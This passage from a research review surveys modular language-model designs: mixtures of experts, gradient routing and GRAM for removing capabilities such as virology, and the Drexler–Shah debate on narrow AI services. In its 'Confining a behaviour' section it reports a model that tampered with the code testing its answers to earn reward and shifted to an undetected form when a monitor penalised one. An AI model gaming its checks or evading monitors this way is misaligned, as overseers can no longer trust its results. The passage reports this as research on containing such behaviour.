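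Removing an irrelevant expert can even appear to improve performance. The later version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, 2026) reports further gains on mathematics after removing the social expert. For two broader sets of tests, though, it reports the best score achieved by either the complete model or a version with one expert removed. This figure can't be lower than the complete model's score, so it is weak evidence that the removed expert was hurting performance.

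In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave experts different stages of a task instead of different subjects. Their model operates a phone by summarizing the screen, planning the next subtask, deciding on an action and writing the command. The researchers trained a separate expert for each of these four stages, then trained the router on labels that gave the right expert for every output token. Finally, they trained everything jointly, still penalizing the router for departing from the labels.

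All four experts process every token, each in its own channel, and the router decides how much each channel contributes to the output. If $H_e$ is the final signal from expert $e$ and $c_e$ is the router's weight for it, the output is computed from

$$\hat H = \sum_e c_e H_e$$

The router's weight $c_e$ scales both an expert's influence and the direct gradient to its signal. When the router gives the planning expert 99% of the weight, the other three share the remaining 1% of both. If the router consistently gives nearly all the weight to the assigned expert, the experts therefore train largely separately, even though they share one loss.

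In the finished model, the router chose the expert that matched the stage 99% of the time, while an ordinary mixture of experts used its experts about evenly at every stage. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 63.4% without the penalty during the joint phase, and to 60.7% without the separate training of the experts, so keeping the roles apart helped performance here. But the 99% mostly measures how well the router learned its labels, and it doesn't show whether the planning expert could also write commands.

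### Specialists that share a frozen part

Joint training after a merger also requires someone to have access to all the data, but a hospital or a publisher may be unable to share its texts. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way for such organizations to train experts separately and combine them without any joint training.

Training starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner turns this model into a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward layers. One copy and the attention layers stay frozen while the owner trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data. Because the frozen layers can't adapt to the private expert, it has to learn to work with them. Co-adaptation normally makes modules hard to exchange, but here every owner's expert adapts to the same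 frozen layers, which remain in the merged model.

The router needs similar care. It scores expert $i$ by multiplying the token's hidden state $x$ by a list of numbers $r_i$, which starts as an average numerical summary of the owner's documents. The owner adjusts $r_i$ while the corresponding list for the public expert, $r_{\text{pub}}$, stays frozen. Joining the experts then only requires collecting their lists into one matrix. One problem remains: each private expert has competed with the public expert but never with the other private ones. Shi and colleagues therefore give it a negative bias $b_i$, so that it beats the public expert only if

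$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

With a bias of −0.5, for example, an expert that scores 2.3 still loses to a public expert that scores 2.0.

Training against a common frozen part improved scores substantially. A version with four experts averaged 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it. Without it, the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3, although the model still contained an expert trained on mathematics. Removing the bias lowered performance by only about one point.

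Training the experts separately hurt performance little. An ordinary mixture trained jointly on all the data, with the same amount of computation, scored 46.3. It outperformed FlexOlmo only with twice the computation, when it scored 51.5. An optional last step, which tunes the router on public text resembling the private data, brought FlexOlmo's score to 47.8.

The full version has eight experts, one trained on public data and the others on seven collections such as news, code and Reddit posts. Its router tends to choose the expert that matches the text, but it also often chooses the public expert. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which each private expert learned to complement the public one. The private experts can therefore be separated from one another, but not from the public model. Four of the eight experts process each token, using 20 billion of the model's 37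 billion parameters, so the model is less sparse than most mixtures of experts.

### Freezing the specialists and training only the selection

If the experts are already good, engineers can leave them unchanged. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, did this with adapters, small sets of added weights that change how a frozen language model behaves. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, to train one adapter each for school mathematics, science questions, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. They then froze all five and trained a router to choose among them.

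An ordinary router would blend the adapters. If $W$ is a weight matrix of the original model and $A_iB_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to it, blending gives

$$W + \sum_i \omega_i A_i B_i$$

where the $\omega_i$ are the router's weights. But each adapter learned its job at full strength, with $\omega_i = 1$. At a weight of 0.7, it makes only 70% of the change it was trained to make. Molavi and colleagues therefore apply exactly one adapter to each token, at full strength.

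As with any router that gives a single expert a fixed weight of 1, the weight then provides no gradient for learning the choice. The usual way around this is called a straight-through estimator. Let $P$ be the router's probabilities, and let $Y_{\text{hard}}$ be a list with a 1 for the chosen adapter and 0 for the others. The model uses

$$Y = \mathrm{sg}(Y_{\text{hard}} - P) + P$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. In the forward direction the two copies of $P$ cancel, which leaves the hard choice. In the backward direction the gradient passes only through the last $P$, as if the choice had been a soft one.

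The table gives average accuracy over the five subjects for two sizes of Llama model.

| How the adapters are used | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone, on its own subject | 72.7% | 79.7% |
| Joined, with only the router trained | 67.5% | 78.7% |
| Joined, with the router and a small attention adapter trained | 72.1% | 79.8% |
| A classifier picks one adapter for the whole prompt | 72.8% | 79.9% |

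In the smaller model, training only the router lowered performance by about five points, even though the adapters' weights had not changed. School mathematics fell most, from 75.4% to 63.5%. The likely cause is that each adapter had learned to process whole prompts by itself but now received signals that other adapters had partly shaped. Training a small extra adapter in the attention layers raised the mathematics score to 73.6%.

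The last row of the table slightly weakens the case for choosing adapters token by token. When every prompt belongs to one subject, a simple classifier identifies the subject more than 99% of the time, and using one adapter for the whole prompt works at least as well as choosing one for each token. To find a case where choosing by token matters, Molavi and colleagues put a mathematics problem and a reading question into the same prompt. Choosing by token gave a better average score than the classifier, with 73.0% against 63.9% on reading, but it did worse on mathematics, with 59.0% against 61.6%.

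### One pool of experts for each document

All of these methods need someone to decide in advance what the specialists should be, but EMO, the mixture-of-experts model introduced at the start, does not. Wang and colleagues trained it from random starting weights on a trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase. Instead of subject labels, they relied on the fact that tokens in the same document are usually about the same subject.

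For each document, training proceeds as follows. The router computes its usual probabilities $p_t$ for every token $t$. The method averages them over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool:

$$\mathcal D = \operatorname{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probabilities of all experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Each token's experts are selected from the pool as usual. A separate shared expert processes every token.

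A tiny case makes the effect visible. Suppose there are four experts, a pool holds two of them, and each token uses one. The document has three tokens:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "enzyme" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "binds" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. In an ordinary model, "the" would go to expert 3, which might come to handle such words in every document. Here "the" goes to expert 2, with a rescaled probability of 0.67. Experts 1 and 2 therefore have to process the whole text together, including common words. Over many documents, this trains groups of experts that can handle everything in a certain kind of text. It probably also leads several groups to learn the same grammar.

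The pool size mattered. In shorter trial runs, Wang and colleagues trained one model with a pool that always held 32 experts and another with a pool whose size they drew at random for each document, from 8 experts to all of them. They then tested both models on MMLU, keeping different numbers of experts.

| Pool size in training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
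| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

With a fixed size, the model performed best with 32 experts to choose from and worse with more. Random sizes improved results at every number of experts tested, most of all at those furthest from 32.

EMO also needs load balancing over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few works against the pools and made training unstable.

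### How well EMO's groups work alone

To extract a group of experts for a subject such as physics, Wang and colleagues run the model on some example questions and rank the experts in each layer by their average router probability. They keep the top-ranked experts and the attention layers, and delete the other experts. A single example prompt containing several worked questions is enough to find a good group.

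With a quarter of the experts, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on average across subjects, and with an eighth it fell by about 3. The standard model's fell by 10 and 15. Because the standard model scored only 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, and guessing gives 25%, these losses removed most of its advantage over guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing experts helped the standard model somewhat, but its accuracy still dropped sharply with small groups. The method hardly mattered for EMO unless the experts were picked at random. Better selection could not make the standard model's experts work well in small groups, so that ability evidently has to come from training.

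In the shorter training runs, a group of 32 experts from EMO matched or beat a standard 32-expert model trained from scratch.

The groups correspond to recognizable subjects. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by their routing, EMO's clusters had descriptions such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, while the standard model's had descriptions such as prepositions and definite articles. One EMO cluster instead held the first token of each document, where the model has no context to go by. By the second token, routing had usually settled into a pattern that often lasted for the rest of the document.

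Wang and colleagues describe the complete model as matching the standard one, but it scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests. It scored 0.8 points lower on a group of multiple-choice tests, 1.8 lower on tests that require a written answer, 0.8 lower on MMLU-Pro and 1.9 lower on school mathematics. It scored 0.4 higher on MMLU. The shorter runs had the same pattern, so the deficits are probably real.

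Separation can also be added late in training. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had already trained on a trillion tokens and used document pools only in the final phase of 50 billion tokens. The table compares this model's MMLU accuracy with EMO's.

| Experts kept | Pools throughout training | Pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
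| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The late version lost 3.5 points with a quarter of the experts and 6.9 with an eighth. These losses are clearly larger than EMO's but much smaller than the standard model's, even though the pools applied to only about 5% of the training. This may be the more useful result for anyone with an existing model.

Putting a group of experts back is harder than taking it out. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues extracted 32 experts, trained them further and returned them to the full model. The model improved but did not do as well as the retrained group alone, possibly because its router could again send tokens to experts without the extra training. The researchers don't report whether the change harmed performance on other subjects, which an engineer would want to know before updating a model one group at a time.

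### What else a separable expert can do

An expert, or a group of experts, that works well on its own may also be able to do many other things. The most direct evidence on this comes from specialists trained separately and tested before merging. Shi and colleagues tested complete models that had each continued training on one collection of data. These models trained without the frozen partner used in FlexOlmo, so they are not identical to the experts inside it.

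| Training after the public model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Programming | Writing news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Mathematics | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Code | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| News | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| Reddit | 56.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 54.1 |

The mathematics model scored three-quarters as high as the code model in programming, much as in earlier work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, so training on one subject can also teach a related one. In other cases, the specialists became narrower through forgetting. The code model's general-knowledge score fell almost to chance, and the news model could no longer program at all. The forgetting was uneven, and the Reddit model kept all its general knowledge. Without an attempt to retrain the lost skills, we can't tell whether they were gone or dormant.

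In FlexOlmo, the frozen public expert supplies general knowledge even if the private experts have forgotten it. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. Removing that expert eliminates the contribution of the private news collection, because no other expert trained on it, but the model can still write news. The public model, which had trained on web text without news articles, already scored 76.0, nearly as high as the news specialist.

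The frozen adapters provide only weak evidence. When the classifier had to pick one adapter for a prompt with two questions, the scores on the two questions added up to more than 125%, so the model answered both correctly on at least a quarter of the prompts. Some of those successes are luck, since the reading questions have yes-or-no answers. Others could be due to the language model that all the adapters share.

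No test of EMO measures how a group chosen for one named subject performs on another. The closest result is for the miscellaneous questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where groups chosen for those questions did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities are localized in particular groups. The result suggests that a small group can't cover everything, but it doesn't show whether a group chosen for health could also answer questions about law.

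Considerable overlap seems likely because the attention layers and the shared expert learn from every document. The randomly sized pools also average about 68 experts, more than half of the total, so a medical document can update experts well outside the group that someone would later extract for medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could disable groups associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, or restrict access to biomedical groups that might be misused. They did not test whether the rest of the model would then lack those abilities.

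## Confining a capability to a removable module

The surest way to keep a capability out of a language model is data filtering, which means removing the relevant text before training. Filtering sets the standard for containment: after engineers delete a module, the rest of the model should do no better in that module's domain than a model trained without the domain's data, and should relearn it no faster. But filtering gives each model one fixed set of capabilities, as the AI company Anthropic points out. To offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, a developer would have to train two models. EMO needs only one, but it lets its groups of experts emerge by themselves. The methods below instead use labels to decide where a model stores what it learns.

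### Routing gradients by label

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed that the label of a training example should determine which parameters the example may update. In its simplest form, the update for an example $x$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where the mask $m(x)$ holds one number for each parameter, usually 0 or 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the mask for virology text is 1 inside a module and 0 elsewhere, the whole network helps to predict the text but only the module learns from it. A stop-gradient between chained modules, by contrast, blocks the same path for all data.

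One procedure for removing a capability adds new neurons to a network, routes the target data to them during training, and then deletes them. A few steps of training on other data repair the damage from the deletion. A test of this procedure used a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, where the target was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When every such story was labelled, filtering them out of the training data made the capability hardest to relearn. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, because filtering left the unlabelled tree stories in the training data. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of data routed.

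### Absorption

This worked even with missing labels, which is surprising. The unlabelled tree stories could update the whole network, so deleting the new neurons should have left much of what the network learned from them. Cloud and colleagues explain the result by an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region, and these features also help predict similar unlabelled examples. That leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features again.

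Two weights are enough to show how this could happen. Suppose the network's prediction for a tree story is $c + m$, where $c$ belongs to the permanent core and $m$ to the removable module. Both start at 0, and the right answer is 1. A fraction $q$ of the stories have labels and update only $m$, while the others update both weights. The two weights have the same gradient, so on average $c$ moves $1-q$ times as fast as $m$. Training stops when they add up to 1, which leaves the core with

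$$c = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

When half the stories are labelled, the core's share of the answer, $c$, ends up at one third. If the developer had filtered out the labelled half instead, training on the remaining stories would have raised $c$ to 1.

For this to work, the module has to be active on unlabelled examples. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each domain its own expert and runs only that expert on the domain's data. When Cloud and colleagues tested it, deleting the tree expert removed nothing unless every story about trees had a label, because the unlabelled ones had gone through the other expert and trained it instead.

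Absorption may also extend to related content. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal signal. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

The best direct evidence comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, with some of the Spanish unlabelled, and tried to confine Spanish to a small set of parameters, which they then deleted. To measure leakage, they estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to learn what remained, and divided that by the amount of unlabelled Spanish. In one run, the unlabelled Spanish came to 144 million tokens, and the model retained as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering always has a leakage of 100%. With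 their method, leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Shilov and colleagues also compared gradient sizes with all masking switched off. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish text produced larger updates in the Spanish parameters than in the others. However, the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

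The mechanism is still in dispute. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, distinguish two effects. An unlabelled example may produce a smaller update overall, as in the two-weight model, or the permanent parameters may receive a smaller share of the update. They use "absorption" only for the second effect and call their own evidence for it weak. In exploratory tests, they did not see the strong separation of gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported.

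### How GRAM works

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is the method that Roland and colleagues used to train the models with removable virology and cybersecurity modules. Each layer adds the output of the core to the outputs of the auxiliary modules, one for each restricted domain:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is switched on and 0 if it is off. Labels set the switches during training and the developer sets them afterwards, so GRAM has no learned router.

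| Training batch | What is active | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General data, usually | Core | Core |
| General data, with probability $p_{cr}$ | Core and one random module | Both |
| Data from a restricted domain | Core and that domain's module | The module always, the core with probability $p_{as}$ |

The core includes the attention layers and everything else outside the modules. Raising the probability $p_{as}$, called auxiliary spread, lets the core learn more from restricted data. This improves the whole model, but the core retains more of what it learned from that data when a module is removed.

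### Loss in units of training

A small difference in loss can represent a lot of training, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss in a domain after $s$ training steps. They then read the curve backwards. If $\ell$ is the loss of the model under test and $\ell_0$ is the ordinary model's final loss, the compute ratio is

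$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}$$

Suppose the ordinary model's virology loss falls to 2.8 after 4,000 steps and 2.5 after 10,000. A model with a virology loss of 2.8 then has a compute ratio of 4,000/10,000, or 0.4, although its loss is only 12% higher. The ratio can exceed 1 if a model has a lower loss than the ordinary one.

Removing a domain doesn't reduce its ratio to 0, because the model also learns grammar and much of the domain's vocabulary from general text. A filtered model learns these too, so it is the right comparison.

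### The story experiment

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table gives average compute ratios for a model with 26 million parameters. The last column gives the ratios for the removed topics after brief fine-tuning on 128 text sequences from each.

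| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, with a separate model for each case | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies of a filtered model, trained further | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
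| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering differ by less than the uncertainty in every column. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics. This only hid the model's knowledge of them, and fine-tuning restored almost all of it. DEMix has the lowest scores on removed topics, but only because it learned little about anything.

The modules also had little effect on one another's domains. With only the alien module switched on, the ratio was 0.99 for alien stories and 0.61 for deadline stories, compared with 0.65 for a filtered model. In one sample, the model continued a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. It introduced a small glowing alien when the module was on and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

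Varying the auxiliary spread shows how much the containment depends on blocking gradients:

| Domain batches that update the core | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

In the second row, the core and the active module always learn together from domain data, as in ordinary joint training. The model performs better on everything, but using a separate module for each topic's data is not enough to contain the topic here. Deleting the module has little effect, and fine-tuning restores performance on the topic almost completely.

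The other probability, $p_{cr}$, controls co-adaptation. When general data always trained the core together with some module, the core came to depend on having one, and its ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 with all modules off. When general data never ran through a module, the ratio was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. At settings in between, it was about 0.93 whether or not a module was on.

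### Specialist domains at 800 million parameters

The larger test used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The general data included papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so a gap in results between the two would reflect content rather than format.

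GRAM's performance was again close to that of filtering on general, kept and removed domains, with a fifth of the training computation. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Increasing a module's strength from 0 to full improved performance in its domain smoothly and left general performance flat.

Adapters added to a filtered model did about as well as GRAM's modules when only one was in use, but they interfered with each other when several were on. GRAM's modules didn't interfere with each other, even though they were never all active at once during training. A developer can therefore get 16 usable combinations of four modules from one training run. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for why GRAM's modules combine better.

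The two methods also differed when half the training data had no labels. In this test, which used models with 400 million parameters, unlabelled batches activated and updated the core and every module. With all the modules removed, the ratio for the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. General performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would produce this pattern, but Roland and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism directly. They also had to shrink the modules to make the method work, and they tested the model only with every module off, so the result doesn't show how well the modules work when switched on.

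### Whether a removed capability comes back

In the relearning test described earlier, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Fine-tuning could repeat the half a million tokens up to 200 times, but they were only 1.3% of the tokens the full model had seen in each domain.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, confined biology to a few of those parameters and then deleted them. Restoring the performance of an ordinary model took fine-tuning on 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as the original training data contained. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed only 13 million. This is strong evidence that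 the deletion removed the knowledge rather than leaving it dormant, though the model was small. Training this way took 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Containment seems to improve with scale. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. Larger models had lower compute ratios in the removed domains, both before and after fine-tuning, and the same was true of larger filtered models. They suggest that a small model gains mostly general language skill from any text, whereas a large one also learns the specialist content, which it can't learn from other text.

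Part of the trend after fine-tuning results from the test's design. The recovery sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew, so its share of a domain's data fell from about 22% for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. The comparison with filtering at each size is still fair because both methods used the same sample.

The largest GRAM model also did better on its kept domain than the trend predicts. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they added up gradients within a batch. Their earlier method had weakened the modules, so they had compensated by training the modules on extra domain data. At 5 billion parameters, they corrected the method but kept the extra data. They trained the two largest sizes only once each.

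### Confinement without blocked gradients

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) confined what a model learned from each source to particular neurons, without blocking any gradients. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activates its own random set of 100 neurons from the pool. The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from every article, while other articles disturb an article's own set far less often. A fact that appears in only one article is therefore learned first in that article's set, which leaves little error to train the shared neurons, much as in absorption.

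Switching off an article's set had much the same effect as retraining the model without the article. It removed the facts found only in that article, except some that the retrained model could also infer, and preserved facts that other articles share. When Ghosal and colleagues did the same for the Harry Potter books in a second model, that model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them.

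This worked, whereas GRAM's modules contained very little without blocking. The difference is likely due to the kind of content. A single article's facts get almost no support from the rest of the data, whereas a whole topic shares much of its content with other text, so the shared parameters can easily learn it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

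All these methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start from mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. They copy the experts that the model uses unusually often for a restricted domain, send that domain's gradients only to the copies, and train the router to use the copies for that domain. They later delete the copies.

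Deleting the copies left much of the hazardous knowledge in the model. In Intern-S2, it lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The score fell to 29.6% only after a further round of unlearning on the remaining parameters. When Jin and colleagues then put the copies back, the score rose to 61.9%. The copies and the rest of the model before this unlearning could therefore each supply much of the knowledge, which had been duplicated more than moved.

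The removal lasted better than ordinary unlearning. After another 250 million tokens of general fine-tuning, the score in a second model, Qwen3.5, rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU. In Intern-S2, the score after removal rose much further, from 29.6% to 55.0%. However, Jin and colleagues kept the copied experts attached during this fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. The test shows that removal can survive a developer's own further training, but it doesn't cover fine-tuning by someone who downloads the released model, which lacks those experts to absorb the updates.

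Performance on related subjects also fell. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in the overall score.

### Confining a behaviour

Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to cheating during reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. It also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could earn the reward by tampering with the test. An automatic monitor caught only one form of tampering. When that form was penalized, the model learned another, which it used in about 26% of its attempts. When flagged attempts instead updated only a removable adapter, deleting the adapter cut all cheating to nearly zero, and the model still improved at the puzzles.

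Absorption can't explain that result, because the undetected forms of cheating never became common during training, when the model was already earning the reward through the detected form. In a second experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters learned from recordings of programming tasks. Half the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. After the deletion, the model never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when told to. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on about 30% of them when told to. Since the routed model cheated less than one trained on recordings without cheating, the deletion did more than undo what the model had learned from the recordings. It changed what the model tends to do, but the test doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to cheat.

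Ward and colleagues warn that the removable adapter may also learn useful skills, because unflagged attempts update it too. They add that what the adapter learns from detected cheating may not cover other kinds of cheating.

### What remains uncertain

Gradient routing can tolerate missing labels, but it needs enough correct ones to establish a module. In GRAM's partial-label test, the missing labels were spread across the data. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in an ordinary chemistry paper. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to this situation, because its labels came from a real classifier and many articles outside biology contain some biology.

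Even perfect labels can't fully separate a restricted domain from the core, because the core has to learn from general science and code, which include much of what that domain requires. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this. After Roland and colleagues posted a summary of GRAM on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge themselves. Someone replied that this would at least take computing power, since the model might have to read millions of tokens on the subject. Containment then depends on how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge, as it already does in the fine-tuning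 tests, and that effort will fall as models need less data to learn.

Roland and colleagues call their research preliminary. They measured loss instead of performance on real tasks, and they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would erode the separation. Independent confirmation is also limited. Alex Cloud, who helped invent gradient routing, co-wrote the GRAM paper and the studies led by Shilov and Ward. Two other groups, Ghosal and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, tested different methods rather than repeating the GRAM experiments.

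## What the evidence means for AI built from narrow components

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI from many focused systems, an approach he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Each system would provide a service, such as translation or vehicle guidance, and together they could do whatever a single general system could, including developing new services. Several of the safety benefits Drexler describes depend on the systems staying distinct. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the pursuit of performance would eventually merge them, and the two debated this by email.

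### Whether broad ability is best built from parts

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes. *Reframing Superintelligence* concedes that if such training scaled efficiently to very broad systems, developers might be unable to identify, separate or test the components. Drexler expects that it won't scale that way, because a general system would have to handle tasks such as conversation, driving and AI research, which have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. It is unclear what training one system on all of them would involve. In 2019, transferring skills was hard even between similar video games, so there seemed to be little reason to train everything together.

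Drexler also argues that a focused component can learn things it would rarely encounter in a single application. For example, children seldom chase balls into the road in front of any particular car but often chase them on playgrounds, so a driving system could benefit from a component that has learned about human behaviour in many settings. He adds that components can be distinct and still "deeply integrated" in their algorithms and representations.

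In reply, Shah predicts that, given enough computing power, data and model capacity, an opaque, integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of services on any particular task. Shah grants that the structured system would cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on. Shah's main evidence is that computer vision, language processing and robotics all improved greatly when researchers replaced modular designs with end-to-end learning. Shah also points out that people who work in several fields often carry useful ideas between them, and that our intuitive understanding of other people is far better than psychology's explicit theories. These points are weaker evidence because they are analogies with human minds.

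Shah predicts that developers will build CAIS-like systems first and gradually replace them with integrated ones. Shah thinks integration would remove the safety benefits, because it would be harder to establish what information a service lacks or to notice malicious behaviour. Even so, Shah thinks integrated systems could plausibly remain specialized for bounded tasks, without pursuing long-term goals of their own.

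Drexler answers that knowledge of one subject helps little with a distant one, whoever is doing the thinking. Organic synthesis, for example, needs few direct links to ancient Greek. Shah suspects that the links look sparse only because human minds are limited, but admits to having no good argument for this. A reader of the exchange suggested connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and measuring how large the connecting weights become. The result would be hard to interpret. As in the robot experiments of An and colleagues, the weights may stay small merely because they started at zero.

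Another reader asked why the services couldn't pass gradients to one another. For example, a language-modelling service might supply representations of text to a translator, several classifiers and a keyboard's autocorrect, and each could send its errors back to improve the representation they all share. Some groups of services would then train jointly while others stayed separate. Shah broadly agreed that such intermediate cases were possible, but expected the shared representation to become less interpretable as the services adapted to it.

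Drexler also allows for joint training. In the emails, he lists ways to integrate a system, including jointly fine-tuning services that often work together and letting them communicate through opaque vectors. He and Shah therefore disagree mainly about how separate the services would remain. The experimental evidence favours Shah on this point, at least when only the shared objective shapes the signals. The readable signals in concept models and teams of language models often acquired unintended uses.

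### One general model in many roles

Language models complicated both positions. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In a 2023 review of his report, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, one language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialization easier, because developers can fit a general model to a role with a prompt or further training. He also conceded that language models weaken, though not decisively, his argument that combining broad abilities in one system adds complexity.

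A specialist made this way is quite different from those in the 2019 report, where Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task, such as vehicle guidance in a translation system, to be "reliably absent". A general language model instructed to translate can still write code and discuss virology. Its role as a translator limits what people use it for but does not contain its other abilities.

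Drexler's 2023 review nevertheless judges that language models fit the report's account of understanding opaque systems from the outside. That seems too generous where the report's argument depends on a component lacking knowledge. The report also argues that a system with very broad knowledge can still keep to a bounded task, and this argument holds up better. But it concerns how a system behaves, so developers would have to support it with behavioural tests, not with claims about what the system doesn't know.

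### Four properties behind the safety claims

The safety case for narrow components relies on four properties. Each requires something different from training, and selective use of the components is not enough to ensure any of them.

| Claimed property | What it requires | What to retest after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| The component lacks certain knowledge | Containment, in the sense that it has no capabilities outside its domain | Whether it learns the missing subject faster than a component that never trained on it |
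| People can read its messages | An interface that keeps its intended meaning, with no important hidden information | Whether the receiver responds properly to corrected messages, and whether it uses anything else in them |
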